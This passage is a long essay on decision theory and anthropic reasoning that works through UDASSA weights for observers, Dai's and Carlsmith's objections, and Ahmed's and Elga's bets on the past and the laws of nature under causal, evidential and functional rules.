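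She is also unsure how much older kinds of agent need the change. An agent with a universal prior might discover a physicalist hypothesis and then behave as the theory recommends. AIXI could not do this, because the hypothesis has to refer to the agent's own source code. AIXI is uncomputable, so it has no finite source code. But an agent with access to a sufficiently powerful computer might find a short program equivalent to itself, and the hypothesis could refer to that program instead.

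## When an action makes an observer easier to locate

Kosoy's theory leaves out the instructions for finding an observer. An older view, UDASSA, makes an observer's weight depend on those instructions. Its name combines "universal distribution", another term for the universal prior, with "absolute self-selection assumption". Dai (1998) proposed an early version in *possibilities for I and Q*, posted to a mailing list where the programmer Hal Finney later developed it. Christiano independently had the same idea in 2011. If UDASSA is right, Anna can give herself more weight by building a tower next to her room.

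### Worlds and locating descriptions

The view gives weights to observer-moments, where an observer-moment is one observer's experience over a time too short to contain any noticeable change. Suppose a scanner recorded the state of Anna's brain at noon as a long string of bits. The weight of that moment is the algorithmic probability of the string. Finney (2005), in *UD + ASSA*, suspected that most of this weight comes from programs with two parts. The first part generates a world, and the second finds the observer in it and prints her. If the parts take n and m bits, the program contributes

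2^-n × 2^-m = 2^-(n + m)

Finney thought that both parts could be short. He estimated that about 300 bits would pick out a brain-sized region of the visible universe, and that the whole locating program might take fewer than 1,000. Writing out Anna's brain state without describing a world around it would take billions of bits.

Penalizing hypotheses for the bits needed to locate an observer rules out some absurd conclusions. A very short program that prints 1, 2, 3 and so on for ever will eventually print the number that encodes Anna at noon. Without the penalty, she would have to conclude that she is probably an entry in that list. But specifying her place in the list takes about as many bits as writing out her brain state, so the counting program adds almost nothing to her weight.

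UDASSA also makes infinite worlds easier to handle. If infinitely many people are in exactly Anna's state, she can't give herself the same probability of being each of them, because infinitely many equal probabilities can't add up to one. UDASSA gives less weight to people who take more bits to locate, and most of these people take so many bits that the total weight stays finite. Christiano presents this as an advantage in *Anthropics in a Tegmark Multiverse*.

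### The tower

Suppose Anna's world contains about a trillion identical rooms, each with one occupant and a number on the door. It takes 40 bits to find an occupant by number. Anna can build an enormous iron tower beside her room, and a program that finds the largest piece of iron and reads the nearest brain needs only 30 bits for its locating part. If the world takes 200 bits to describe, the locating program's contribution to her weight rises from 2^-240 to 2^-230, a factor of 1,024. Her room number still works too, so her total weight is 1,025 times what it was. (This assumes that the world's description needs no extra bits for the tower.)

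Comments on *what does solomonoff induction say about brain duplication* contain similar examples. In one, a gigantic iron arrow points at one of two cameras. In another, a tiny black hole sits next to one of a few trillion identical computers.

The 30-bit instruction has the same length whether or not Anna builds the tower. Without the tower, it picks out whoever lives beside the largest existing piece of iron, say a man called Carl. Building the tower therefore takes weight away from Carl, since only his 40-bit room number then picks him out.

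Like complexity in general, this weight can enter Anna's calculation as a probability or as part of what she values.

### Weight as a probability

Suppose Anna wakes up without knowing which room she is in. Exactly two people are in her state, one in the East room and one in the West room, and each has a 40-bit room number. Tomorrow the person in the East room will receive a prize worth 100 units, and the person in the West room will receive nothing. Each of them has a lever that puts up the tower beside the East room. Pulling it costs 10 units, and one pull is enough.

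If Anna follows causal decision theory, she reasons that she was already in one of the rooms when she woke, and that pulling the lever won't move her. If q is her probability of being in the East room, pulling is worth 100q − 10 and not pulling is worth 100q, so she doesn't pull the lever, whatever q is.

If the tower goes up, the person in the East room has 1,025 times as much weight as the other. Anna's probability of being in the East room is then 0.999, so pulling is worth 89.9. If neither of them pulls, the probability is 1/2 and she expects 50. An evidential Anna therefore pulls. The tower goes up only after she chooses, but this matters little, because a program that generates all of history can find the tower first and then read the occupant of the East room at an earlier time. This takes a few more bits, which the figures ignore.

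This use of the weights has another strange result. If worlds where she pulls the lever and worlds where she doesn't are equally simple, observers in her position have 513 times as much weight in the worlds where she pulls it. So even before she has thought about whether to pull the lever, she should be almost certain that she will.

Under the functional rule, Anna sets the output for both people, since both run her decision function. But there is one person in each room whatever the output is, and the output doesn't determine which of them she is, so she keeps q fixed and doesn't pull the lever. If she recalculated the weights for each output, she would pull the lever, because the weights depend logically on what the world program does. She had a reason to count a similar dependence in Ben's case, because Ben acted on the forecast, but here only Anna acts on the weights.

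Finney also applied the weights to the future. He thought that somebody who faces a future with a low weight and one with a high weight should expect to experience the one with the high weight. If a tower could change what Anna is likely to experience next, a causal agent would count that as an effect of building it. But UDASSA gives weights only to separate moments, and doesn't settle which later moment continues an earlier one. Suppose a machine copies Anna and then copies the copy. Three people now exist, perhaps with equal weights, but Anna would also need a theory of personal identity to determine whether she should have given a probability of 1/2 or 1/3 to remaining the original.

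### Weight as a degree of concern

Now suppose Anna knows which room is hers, and the weight of a future experience measures how much she cares about it. Her future is worth 100 units before weighting, and the effort of building the tower would reduce that to 90. If we set her present weight at 1, not building is worth 100 and building is worth 1,025 × 90 = 92,250. Building the tower causes the 30-bit description to locate her, so even the causal rule counts the whole gain. She would still build it if the effort reduced her future's worth to a tenth of a unit before weighting.

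If she expected a miserable future, she should instead give something up to stay inconspicuous. If she cares about Carl by the same standard as herself, she also has to subtract what he loses from what she gains. When their futures are equally good, the tower only transfers weight from him to her, so she spends 10 units with no overall gain.

The tower also makes Anna's past experiences easier to locate, since a program can find the tower and then go back in time. If she also cares about past experiences, she would have a reason to build it on the last day of a happy life. She doesn't have this reason if she cares only about future experiences, as the calculation above assumes.

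The evidential and functional rules give the same verdict as the causal rule if nobody else's choice is linked to Anna's. But suppose all the occupants run her decision function in the same situation. If it outputs "build", a trillion identical towers go up, and specifying one of them again takes about 40 bits. Building is then worth 90 and not building 100, so evidential and functional agents don't build. A causal agent takes the other occupants' choices as given. She builds if she expects them not to, but doesn't if she expects them all to build, because hers would then be the only room without a tower and so easy to describe.

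| | Weight as probability (East and West rooms) | Weight as concern, others choose independently | Weight as concern, all run the same function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal rule | Don't build | Build | Depends on what she expects of the others |
| Evidential rule | Build | Build | Don't build |
| Functional rule | Don't build | Build | Don't build |

On this reading, Anna has a reason to build the tower only if she cares about experiences in proportion to how easy they are to locate, and it is hard to see why she should. If the weights only express concern, she may care equally about the occupants of all trillion rooms, and then the tower gains her nothing. Dai concludes in *"UDT2" and "against UD+ASSA"* that such weights can be subjective. In an earlier exchange with Dai, *relevance of the real measure* (2001), Finney argued that nobody can set the weights as they like, because the weights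 determine what a person will actually experience as a result of an act. His position gives Anna a stronger reason to take the weights seriously, but it requires the missing account of which experiences come next.

### Dai's die

Dai's *against UD+ASSA, part 1* (2007) gives a reason for abandoning the view. Suppose a mad scientist has destroyed Anna's brain while scanning it and now runs her as a computer simulation. She can't escape, but he will support her family if she wins a game. He rolls a fair ten-sided die numbered 0 to 9, and she has to guess whether it landed on 0. If it did, he makes 90 extra copies of her before she answers. The copies are identical and deterministic, so they all give the same answer.

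The ten possible results correspond to ten equally weighted worlds. The world with a 0 contains 91 copies of Anna, and each of the other nine contains one. If every copy has the same weight, Anna should give a probability of 0.91 to being in the world with the 0. Dai would answer "no" even though this probability seems to favour "yes", because "no" helps her family in nine worlds and "yes" helps them in only one. For Dai, this choice depends on the weight of the outcomes, not the weight of the person choosing.

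Stathis Papaioannou replied on the mailing list that the case is lopsided because the scientist copies Anna but not her family. If the prize were a pleasant hour for each copy, answering "yes" would produce 91 such hours and "no" would produce nine. Finney pointed out that if the copies lived apart for a few days and became different people, most of us would find it compelling that Anna is probably in the larger group, yet would still want her to answer "no". He took this to show that the thought experiment was flawed. Dai answered that if people end up ignoring the probability, they don't need it. Dai (2001) had already suggested in *no need for anthropic reasoning* that people choose by considering what would happen if all instances of themselves made the same choice.

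Dai's case seems to count more against some ways of using the 0.91 than against the figure itself. If the scientist reads one randomly chosen copy's answer, an evidential copy treats her own answer as proof of what the others will say, so "yes" is worth 0.91 to her and "no" 0.09. A causal copy holds the other answers fixed. In the world with the 0, the scientist has only a 1 in 91 chance of reading this copy's answer, so "yes" gains her 0.91 × 1/91 = 0.01 there. "No" gains her 0.09 in the other worlds, so she answers "no", as Dai recommends, while still accepting the 0.91.

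A functional agent would say "yes", like the evidential agent, if she used the probability of 0.91 and also set the answers of all the copies at once. This would mistakenly count the copies twice, once in the probability and again in the effects of the choice. She avoids this if she keeps the original weights of the ten worlds, as in updateless decision theory, and compares 0.1 for "yes" with 0.9 for "no".

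### Whether copies add weight

A comment on Dai's post questions the 0.91 for the same reason as the trillion replicas of Ben's planet. Picking out one of 91 copies takes about 6.5 bits, so all 91 together would have no more weight than a single Anna, and the probability of a 0 would stay at 0.1.

Whether this is right depends on how the shortest program finds a copy. If it uses coordinates in space, specifying a given set of coordinates takes the same number of bits whether the scientist runs one computer or 91, so each new copy adds weight. If it lists everybody in Anna's state and picks, for example, the fifth, it needs more bits when the list is longer, and the copies share a fixed weight. Finney held that even exact copies count. People still disagree about which answer follows from the universal prior, as in the discussion under *Down with Solomonoff Induction, up with the Presumptuous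 Philosopher*.

The same uncertainty affects the Sleeping Beauty problem, a standard puzzle about this kind of probability. Researchers put a woman to sleep and toss a fair coin. If the coin lands heads, they wake her once. If it lands tails, they wake her twice and erase her memory in between. According to Issa Rice's wiki page *UDASSA*, she should give heads a probability of 1/3 if all three possible awakenings take equally many bits to locate, and 1/2 if each awakening after tails takes one extra bit.

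Even if copies share a fixed weight, Dai's argument still works in another form. Suppose that when the die shows 0, the scientist puts a huge iron arrow next to Anna's computer instead of making copies, and the arrow makes her ten bits easier to locate. The odds that she is in that world are then 1,024 to 9, a probability of 0.991. Answering "no" still helps her family in nine of the ten worlds.

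### Carlsmith's objections

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examined UDASSA at length in 2021. He is fairly open to the universal prior as a model of ideal reasoning, and he grants that it helps with infinite worlds. His main complaint is that nobody knows which locating descriptions are short, so nobody knows what UDASSA implies even in simple cases.

To show this, he imagines that God tosses a coin and creates ten identical people if it lands heads and 90 in a similar arrangement if it lands tails. The ten people are in rooms with prime numbers in one direction and ever larger hats in the other, and pigeons on some of the hats sing Britney Spears songs. A reasoner who favours worlds in proportion to how many people share her evidence gives heads a probability of 1/10. One who thinks of herself as a random member of whichever group exists gives it 1/2. Under UDASSA, the probability depends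 on whether the shortest description that locates her uses the primes, the hats, the pigeons or something nobody has thought of.

Carlsmith also doubts that the shortest program divides neatly into a part for the world and a part for the observer. A program might save bits by using some for both, for instance by reading the description of the laws of nature a second time as coordinates. Then one couldn't hold the world's 200 bits fixed and compare only the 40 and the 30.

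In *Problems with the Universal Distribution*, Finney (2005) worried about the choice of universal machine and about the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which the universe constantly splits into branches. A description that locates an observer would have to specify a branch as well as a place, and he thought this would take so many bits that such a universe would add almost nothing to any observer's weight.

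Carlsmith thinks it would be strange to base beliefs on the shortest descriptions, even if someone discovered them. He imagines a person who wakes once in Room 1 and once in Room 2, with no memory of the other awakening. On his example machine, each extra binary digit divides the weight by three. "1" has one digit and "2" is "10" in binary, so she gives Room 1 a probability of 75%. At each awakening, somebody offers her a bet that pays $30 in Room 1 and costs $70 in Room 2. Its expected value is 0.75 × $30 − 0.25 × $70 = $5, so she accepts both times and is certain to lose $40 in total. This seems a serious objection to using the weights as probabilities, at least for anyone who cares about both awakenings.

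Treating the weights as degrees of concern avoids the claim that Room 1 attracts people. But on the same machine, someone who used them this way would care 27 times as much about the person in Room 1 as about an identical person in Room 10, even though both are equally real and an injury would hurt them equally. Carlsmith compares this to favouring people with green hats.

One response to the uncertainty is to guess what the universal prior would imply. Carlsmith considers treating the people in a single world as about equally likely, since he sees no reason to favour one room over another. But if Anna accepts the concern reading, she still has a case for building the tower despite her ignorance. Suppose she thinks there is a probability p that the tower multiplies her weight by 1,025, and that otherwise it has no effect. Building is better if 90 × (1 + 1,024p) is more than 100, so whenever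 p is above about one in 9,200. The same reasoning would apply to painting her door, wearing a large hat or moving closer to a black hole, and she has no good way to compare these options. Carlsmith advises against making important decisions on such grounds when common sense opposes them.

### Thicker computers

The dispute over locating descriptions also affects computers that run minds. Christiano considers a computer two atoms thick that runs a simulated person and is then split into two computers, each one atom thick and running the same simulation. Bostrom (2006), in *Quantity of experience*, had asked whether two such identical physical systems produce one experience or two. If splitting the computer doubled the weight of the experience, it would matter exactly when one computer became two, and there may be no exact moment. Christiano therefore wants the total weight to stay the same.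 He argues that a description can point to either layer of the thick computer, so its simulation already has twice the weight of one on a thin computer. In the terms of *Anthropics in a Tegmark Multiverse*, splitting doubles the number of copies but makes each harder to specify.

Dai asked whether anyone would really act on this view. Suppose a simulated Anna must either move from the thick computer to a thin one or be shut down if a coin toss lands tails. Both options halve the weight of her future, so on this view she ought to be indifferent between them, even though she would notice no change if she moved. Carlsmith adds that Christiano assumes a locating description that picks out atoms. If the shortest description picked out whole computers, thickness would make no difference. Carlsmith is also less troubled by a vague boundary between one computer and two, since philosophers accept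 vagueness in many other things that matter.

A locating program could also find the computer at an early time and then follow it. If the computer became thinner, the program would need almost no extra bits to keep following it, so Anna would lose hardly any weight by moving to thinner hardware gradually. If the computer split in two, the program would need one more bit to specify which half to follow, and the two halves would share the original weight. This keeps the total constant, as Christiano wanted, without making thicker computers count for more, but nobody has shown that such a program is the shortest.

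## When a bet turns on the laws of nature or the past

If the laws of nature are deterministic, they and a complete description of the world at one time entail everything that happens at every other time, including what Anna will do this afternoon. She causes neither the laws nor the distant past, but if she did anything else, one or the other would have to be different. A causal agent wants to hold fixed whatever she doesn't cause, but if she holds both fixed, she has only one act left to consider. Schwarz explains in *Decision-making under determinism* that this problem underlies two bets that Arif Ahmed has used to attack the causal rule.

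### A bet on the past

In *Causal Decision Theory is false*, Ahmed describes a man called Billy who has a claim written on a slip of paper in his pocket. Suppose Billy offers Anna two bets on the claim. Bet 1 stakes $1 at odds of ten to one, and Bet 2 stakes $10 at one to ten. Billy then tells her the claim is that yesterday the world was in a state that would cause her to take Bet 2 now.

| | Claim true | Claim false |
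|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | $10 | −$1 |
| Bet 2 | $1 | −$10 |

Anna trusts Billy. She also believes in soft determinism, the view that people choose freely even though the past and the laws determine what they choose. If q is her probability for the claim, Bet 1 is worth 10q − (1 − q), or 11q − 1, and Bet 2 is worth q − 10(1 − q), or 11q − 10. Bet 1 is worth $9 more whatever q is, so Anna takes it if she follows causal decision theory. But if she takes Bet 1, the past determined her to do so, so the claim is false and she loses $1. If she takes Bet 2, the claim is true and she wins $1. She therefore takes Bet 2 if she follows evidential decision theory.

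The $10 prize and the $10 loss can't happen, just as two copies of one program can't get unequal payoffs when they play the prisoner's dilemma against each other. Ahmed argues that a causal theorist can't simply delete these outcomes from the table. Before she chooses, Anna gives the claim some probability between zero and one, and the causal rule requires her to use that probability for both bets.

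This assumes that the claim doesn't depend causally on her choice, so Ahmed words it more carefully. Anna takes Bet 1 by raising her hand and Bet 2 by lowering it. The claim is now that the state of the world on Christmas Day, 10 million BC, together with the actual laws, determines that she lowers her hand. Ahmed uses David Lewis's account of what would have happened if somebody had acted differently. On that account, the world would have been exactly the same until shortly before the act, when a "small miracle", such as one extra neuron firing, would have broken the actual laws. The world of 10 million BC is then the same whichever bet Anna considers.

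Anna could therefore win Bet 1 only in a world where the actual laws fail, and Ahmed concludes that taking it amounts to betting against those laws. A bookmaker who understood this could take $1 from her every time she agreed to play.

Causal theorists might accept this loss, as they already accept that people who take two boxes in Newcomb's problem end up poorer. Ahmed replies that many thoughtful people favour two boxes even when the predictor never errs, whereas everyone he has asked prefers Bet 2. The causal theorists he asked denied that their rule recommends Bet 1. They also cannot dismiss the case as science fiction, because soft determinism, unlike belief in infallible predictors, is a common view.

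Giving up determinism doesn't remove the difficulty either. Suppose the laws make a certain past state 20% probable given that Anna raises her hand, and 80% probable given that she lowers it. Raising it pays $3 if the state obtained and loses $1 otherwise. Lowering it pays $1 if the state obtained and loses $3 otherwise. Raising her hand is $2 better in either case, so the causal rule favours it. But given the probabilities the laws support, she should expect to lose 20 cents by raising her hand and gain 20 cents by lowering it. *Causation, decision theory, and Bell's theorem* (Cavalcanti 2009) reaches a similar result for experiments on entangled particles, whose measured properties are correlated even at a distance. A causal agent who gives any probability to certain causal accounts of these correlations should sometimes bet against quantum mechanics, whatever evidence she collects.

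In *Fixing the Past and the Laws (EDC, ch.5)*, Schwarz has two complaints about Ahmed's bet. The first concerns the word "actual". Suppose somebody offers Anna a bet on the statement "everything is just as it actually is". The statement can't be false, so she should bet on it. But if she had bet against it, something would have been different from how it actually is, and she would seem to have won. The statement is trivially true when she considers it by itself, but it becomes a very specific claim about one world when she considers what would have happened if she had bet differently. Schwarz thinks that Ahmed's reference to the actual laws allows the same confusion. The second complaint is about how Billy settles the bet. If he watches Anna's hand and infers from it what the past must have been, her payoff depends on her hand, which she controls. Even an agent who follows causal decision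 theory would then take Bet 2.

A bet can avoid both problems if it names a particular system of laws and pays out according to the ancient state of the world itself. Schwarz thinks this version resembles Newcomb's problem, with the distant past as the predictor, and he is inclined to choose the act that is better whatever the past was like. So Ahmed's verdict is less universal than his survey suggests, at least when the bet is worded this way.

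### A bet on the laws

Schwarz does share Ahmed's intuition about the other bet, from Ahmed's *Causal Decision Theory: A Counterexample* (2013). *Confession of a causal decision theorist* (Elga 2021) gives a slightly modified version. Let D be the proposition that certain deterministic regularities are laws of nature without exception. Anna's evidence favours D. She can endorse D by raising her hand or deny it by keeping her hand down, and she cares only about endorsing a truth or denying a falsehood. If she is 90% sure of D, it seems obvious that she should endorse it.

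Elga pairs this with a bet on the past. Let H be the proposition that the state of the world at the first moment of 1900, together with D, entails that Anna raises her hand. H is about the state of the world in 1900 and can be true even if D is false. Anna gets $1,000,000 if H is true, whatever she does, and another $1,000 if she keeps her hand down. These are the payoffs of Newcomb's problem, so a causal theorist would expect her to keep it down.

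In either case, the causal rule's recommendation depends on what she holds fixed when she supposes that she acts otherwise. Suppose she is equally likely to raise her hand or keep it down, whether or not D is true. Suppose also that if D is false, H is equally likely to be true or false and has no connection with her choice. Then the probability that D is true and entails that she raises her hand is 0.45, and so is the probability that D is true and entails that she keeps it down.

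If she holds the laws fixed, D keeps its probability of 0.9 whether she supposes that she raises her hand or that she keeps it down. Supposing that she raises it means supposing that the world of 1900 was one that leads to this under D, so H has a probability of 0.95. If she supposes that she keeps it down, H has a probability of 0.05.

If she holds the past fixed, H keeps its probability of 0.5. But when she supposes that she raises her hand, every world where D had determined her to keep it down becomes a world with a small miracle, so D is false there. The probability of D falls to 0.45, as it does when she supposes that she keeps her hand down.

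| | Laws fixed | Past fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Endorse D (raise hand) | 0.9 | 0.45 |
| Deny D (keep hand down) | 0.1 | 0.55 |
| Bet on 1900: raise hand | $950,000 | $500,000 |
| Bet on 1900: keep hand down | $51,000 | $501,000 |

An agent who holds the laws fixed bets sensibly on D but gives up the $1,000, as an evidential agent would. An agent who holds the past fixed takes the $1,000 but denies a theory she thinks is 90% likely.

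She can't hold the probabilities of both H and D fixed. If she supposes that she raises her hand, D can be true only if H is true, so D can't be more probable than H. If she supposes that she keeps it down, D can be true only if H is false, so D can't be more probable than not-H. The probabilities of H and not-H add up to 1, so if neither H nor D changed in probability with the supposed act, the probability of D could be at most 1/2.

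### Elga's dilemma

Elga proves that the trouble doesn't depend on any particular account of causation or counterfactuals. Three claims that each appeal to causal theorists can't all be true.

1. The bet on the laws is possible, and Anna should endorse D.
2. The bet on 1900 is possible, and she should keep her hand down.
3. Some suppositional decision theory gives the right answer in all such cases.

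In a suppositional theory, the value of an act is its expected utility, calculated with the probabilities the agent has on the supposition that she does it. Any definition of supposition is allowed if the resulting probabilities are coherent and make the act certain. The evidential rule is a suppositional theory that uses conditional probability for this purpose. The causal theories of Lewis, Skyrms, Stalnaker and Joyce are also suppositional.

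The proof uses letters for the unknown probabilities.

| | H and D | H, not D | D, not H | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supposing she raises her hand | a | b | 0 | c |
| Supposing she keeps it down | 0 | d | e | f |

The two zeros mark combinations that logic rules out. If D is true and H is false, for instance, she can't raise her hand.

In the bet on the laws, endorsing D is worth a, the probability that D is true if she raises her hand. Denying it is worth d + f, the probability that D is false if she doesn't. Endorsing is better only if a is greater than d + f.

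In the bet on 1900, H has a probability of a + b if she raises her hand and d if she keeps it down. If a + b were even slightly greater than d, a large enough prize for H would make raising her hand the better act. Elga's second claim covers prizes of every size, so a + b can't be greater than d.

Put together, these give

a ≤ a + b ≤ d ≤ d + f < a

which is impossible, because a can't be less than itself. Elga thinks that one can reasonably reject any of the three claims, but that each rejection has a cost, and he doesn't choose between them.

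### Fusco's reply

In *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, Melissa Fusco tries to keep the verdicts on both bets. She objects that the proof uses the same set of probabilities for both. Under the causal rule, leaning towards an act can change its value, as it did for the assassin. Learning what the prizes are can change what an agent expects to do, and so change her other probabilities. Two people who start with the same probabilities but face different bets may therefore have different probabilities by the time they act.

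Fusco gives the example of a woman in Hoboken, New Jersey, who can stay there or take a free bus to Secaucus. A very good predictor has left her $10 in Hoboken if she was going to stay, or $15 in Secaucus if she was going to go. She is used to staying and starts out 75% confident that she will, so staying is worth $7.50 to her and going $3.75. As she becomes surer that she will stay, staying looks even better, so in Skyrms's model of deliberation she stays.

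Now suppose a different predictor has put $20 in her bank account if she was going to stay, and has also left $5 in Secaucus, which she can collect only by going there. This is Newcomb's problem, and going is better by $5 whatever she expects to do. So she goes, and on the way she becomes increasingly confident that her account is empty. She started with the same probabilities in both cases but finished with different ones. Fusco argues that if Elga's proof shows only that nobody can make both of a causal theorist's choices using the same final probabilities, it doesn't refute the causal rule.

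If the woman faces both predictors at once, she has a single new problem, in which staying pays $30 or nothing and going pays $25 or $20, depending on the prediction. Neither choice is better under every prediction, so a causal theorist has no prior commitment to either. With her starting probabilities, going has an expected value of $23.75 and staying $22.50, so she goes. Fusco treats a combination of Elga's two bets the same way.

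However, the New Jersey cases do not closely parallel Elga's, because a single set of probabilities supports both of the woman's choices, while no set supports both choices in Elga's cases. When she is 75% confident of staying, she does better by staying in the first New Jersey case and by going in the second, so her changing expectations are not needed to explain the difference.

Changing the probabilities also seems unlikely to help Anna. Fusco holds that in the bet on 1900, keeping her hand down is better however likely she thinks she is to raise it. But then a + b can't be greater than d at any stage of her deliberation, and Elga's argument shows that endorsing D isn't better at any stage either. On the earlier figures, if Anna holds the past fixed and has a probability of r of raising her hand, endorsing D is worth 0.9r and denying it is worth 0.1 + 0.9r, so denying D is better by 0.1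 even when she is certain that she will endorse it. To favour both keeping her hand down and endorsing D, she would have to hold the laws fixed in one bet and the past in the other, and a change in her expectations about her own act doesn't explain why she should. Fusco deliberately says little about how supposing works, and thinks the practical question doesn't depend on whether the past or the laws would have been different, but Elga's proof seems to show that it does.

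### Revised causal theories

The simplest revision is to hold the laws fixed and let the past vary. *Against Counterfactual Miracles* (Dorr 2016) discusses a puzzle about what would have been different if somebody had blinked once more than she did. It seems natural to say that the distant past would have been the same and that the laws would have been the same, but in a deterministic world these can't both be right. According to Schwarz, Dorr makes a strong case that the past depends on the present in this sense, and a causal rule built on Dorr's view gives Ahmed's preferred answers to both bets.

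Ahmed objects that a theory relying on a non-causal dependence doesn't deserve the name "causal". Schwarz would still prefer such a theory to the evidential rule, but he shares some of the worry. If Anna gave up $1,000 by raising her hand, H would be true, but not because she raised her hand. Her act would cause nothing good, so it is unclear why it should count as good.

Kment proposes that when Anna evaluates an act, she should assume that it is compatible with all the facts her decision doesn't causally affect. Elga describes this, roughly, as conditioning on that compatibility before calculating the act's utility. In Billy's bet, Bet 1 is compatible with the past and the laws only if they didn't determine her to take Bet 2, so on that assumption Bet 1 loses $1. By the same reasoning, Bet 2 wins $1, so she takes it.

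This also applies to the earlier figures if both acts are compatible with the facts whenever D is false. Raising her hand is then compatible with the facts with probability 0.45 + 0.1, or 0.55. Given that it is, D has probability 0.45/0.55, or 0.82, so endorsing D is worth 0.82 and denying it 0.18. But H is now also much more probable given that raising her hand is compatible with the facts (0.91) than given that keeping it down is (0.09), so in the bet on 1900 she raises her hand and gives up the $1,000. Kment wants to keep the causal verdict in Newcomb's original problem, but on Elga's rough statement of the view, that looks difficult for someone who is certain of determinism. For her, an act is compatible with the past and the laws only if she is going to do it, so assuming that it is compatible gives her the same information as conditioning on the act.

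Others want to hold both the past and the laws fixed. Gallow (2022), in *Causal counterfactuals without miracles or backtracking*, proposes an account on which it is true that the laws would not have been violated if Anna had chosen differently, and also true that the initial conditions of the universe would have been the same. No possible world where she chooses differently could make both true, so such an account can't work by describing one. Williamson and Sandgren (2021), in *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory*, argue that a causal agent can bet sensibly on the laws if the truth of certain conditionals depends on facts about the actual world. One of their methods uses impossible worlds, which Schwarz had suggested earlier. With impossible worlds, the two zeros in Elga's table need not be zeros, and the proof no longer works. Elga worries that this gives up fairly basic assumptions about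 how supposing works, which would then need to be replaced.

Elga also considers letting the context determine what stays fixed, so that Anna holds the laws fixed when she bets on the laws and the past fixed when she bets on the past. That would give both verdicts directly. Mixed cases, such as Elga's two bets combined, are harder because nobody has a general rule for what to hold fixed when the laws and the past both affect the payoff.

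A more radical reply is that these aren't genuine decisions. In Joyce's view, if D is true, one of Anna's two acts is impossible for her, though she doesn't know which, so she has a decision to make only if D is false. The awkward result is that in the worlds where D is false, she does better by denying it. Schwarz now leans towards a different version, in which there is no fact about what she should do in either bet, because supposing an act may be undefined when the payoffs concern such propositions.

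Ahmed argues that the causal rule can be saved only by modifying it in a way that entails incompatibilism, the view that nobody acts freely in a deterministic world. He thinks this counts against the rule. People have to make choices whether or not physicists find that the laws are deterministic, and a decision theory should apply to those choices. This is a strong reply to anyone who says that the causal rule doesn't apply to Anna's choice, since she can't wait until the physics is settled to decide whether to raise her hand.

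One could also say that Anna does cause the past. On an agency theory of causation, causes are roughly whatever a free agent could use to control something else, so a correlation counts as causal if it would survive her free choice. Billy's claim would then depend causally on her bet. Ahmed replies that in a deterministic world every act would have to affect all of its causes, however remote, and that a theory with this consequence is no longer about causation. But he grants that readers who accept it may conclude that everybody influences the distant past. Price (2011), in *Causation, Chance and the Rational Significance of Supernatural Evidence*, defends the related view that part of what causation means is that beliefs about causes constrain the conditional probabilities in the evidential formula. Price would take one box in the most "supernatural" versions of Newcomb's problem and describe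 them as cases where causation itself is strange.

### The functional rule

Under the functional rule, the verdicts depend on how one draws the map of logical dependence, and one plausible map gives Ahmed's answers. Using D to predict Anna's action from the state of the world in 1900 would require working out what happens in her brain, and so computing her decision function. If she supposes that the function outputs "raise", the result of that calculation changes too, and H is true if it describes the result. She can suppose this while holding the state of the world in 1900 and the laws fixed. She therefore endorses D, which is worth 0.9 to her, and raises her hand in the bet on 1900. She also takes Bet 2 from Billy.

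The result is different if H is just a list of physical states, one of which the world may have been in. Unless somebody drew up the list by predicting her, whether the world was in one of those states doesn't depend on her decision function. So she keeps her hand down for the $1,000 and still endorses D, although according to Elga's proof no suppositional theory can combine those two verdicts. Like the causal theorists who use impossible worlds, she avoids the proof by giving weight to cases where D and the past entail one act and she does the other. She therefore also needs the missing account of logically impossible suppositions.

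### Laws as the best summary

All these arguments treat the laws as something that an act can't affect. That isn't obvious on Lewis's influential best-system account, on which the laws of nature are the regularities that serve as axioms in the true system that best combines simplicity with strength. A system is strong if it implies a lot about what happens. Philosophers call this account Humean because the laws only summarize events and don't govern them. The events they summarize include Anna's acts.

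Suppose the answers of the hundred people on the charity's list were the entire history of a small world, and that the ninety-nine envelopes sealed before Anna's choice all hold gifts. If she gives, "everybody gives" is true, short and complete, so it is a law. If she keeps her money, that sentence is false, and the best system might instead contain "everybody except number fifty gives". Her choice is part of what makes the law true, as one vote is part of what makes a majority, but she doesn't cause the law to exist the way she causes an envelope to contain ten dollars.

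A causal rule should count this if Anna cares about the law itself. If her vote decided an election, it would be strange for her to ignore that merely because a vote is part of a majority and not a cause of it. The causal formula should then hold fixed the weights of hypotheses about the other ninety-nine choices, and treat the law as part of the outcome. A causal agent who values the law only as a sign of how generous the others were should still ignore it.

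The Humean account also affects the bet on the laws. Elga notes that one could reject the claim that Anna should endorse D by holding that, in a deterministic world, her choice influences what the laws are. He reports that Adam Bales is sympathetic to this idea if the Humean account is right. In *Decision and Dependence*, Bales (2017) defends the causal rule more generally and argues that objections based on the laws of nature misconstrue it. Hitchcock has suggested a version of the rule that would count an influence on the laws even if it isn't causal. Whether or not the influence is causal, Anna could hold the past fixed and treat D as partly up to her. Denying D is then worth 0.55 and endorsing it 0.45, as in the earlier table. So the Humean account can explain why a causal agent would bet against a theory she believes, but it doesn't make the bet look any more sensible. Ahmed uses Lewis's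 definition and thinks that little in his argument depends on it.

In a world as large as ours, one act could hardly affect how simple the laws are. Lewis's definition leaves open how to measure simplicity and strength, but description length is one option. Suppose D would be the best system except that Anna does something it forbids. The best system has to be true, so D is not a law, and anyone who bet on it loses. But we can add a clause to D for this one exception. If Finney's 300 bits are enough to locate Anna, the new system need be only a few hundred bits longer than D, and it agrees with D everywhere else.

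Anna's act could replace D with an entirely different system only if the two were already almost equally good. Suppose D leads its nearest rival by between zero and a trillion bits, with every number in this range equally likely. The chance that the lead is under 300 bits is then about three in ten billion. If Anna would gain 100 units of utility from the other laws, this chance is worth 0.00000003 units to her.
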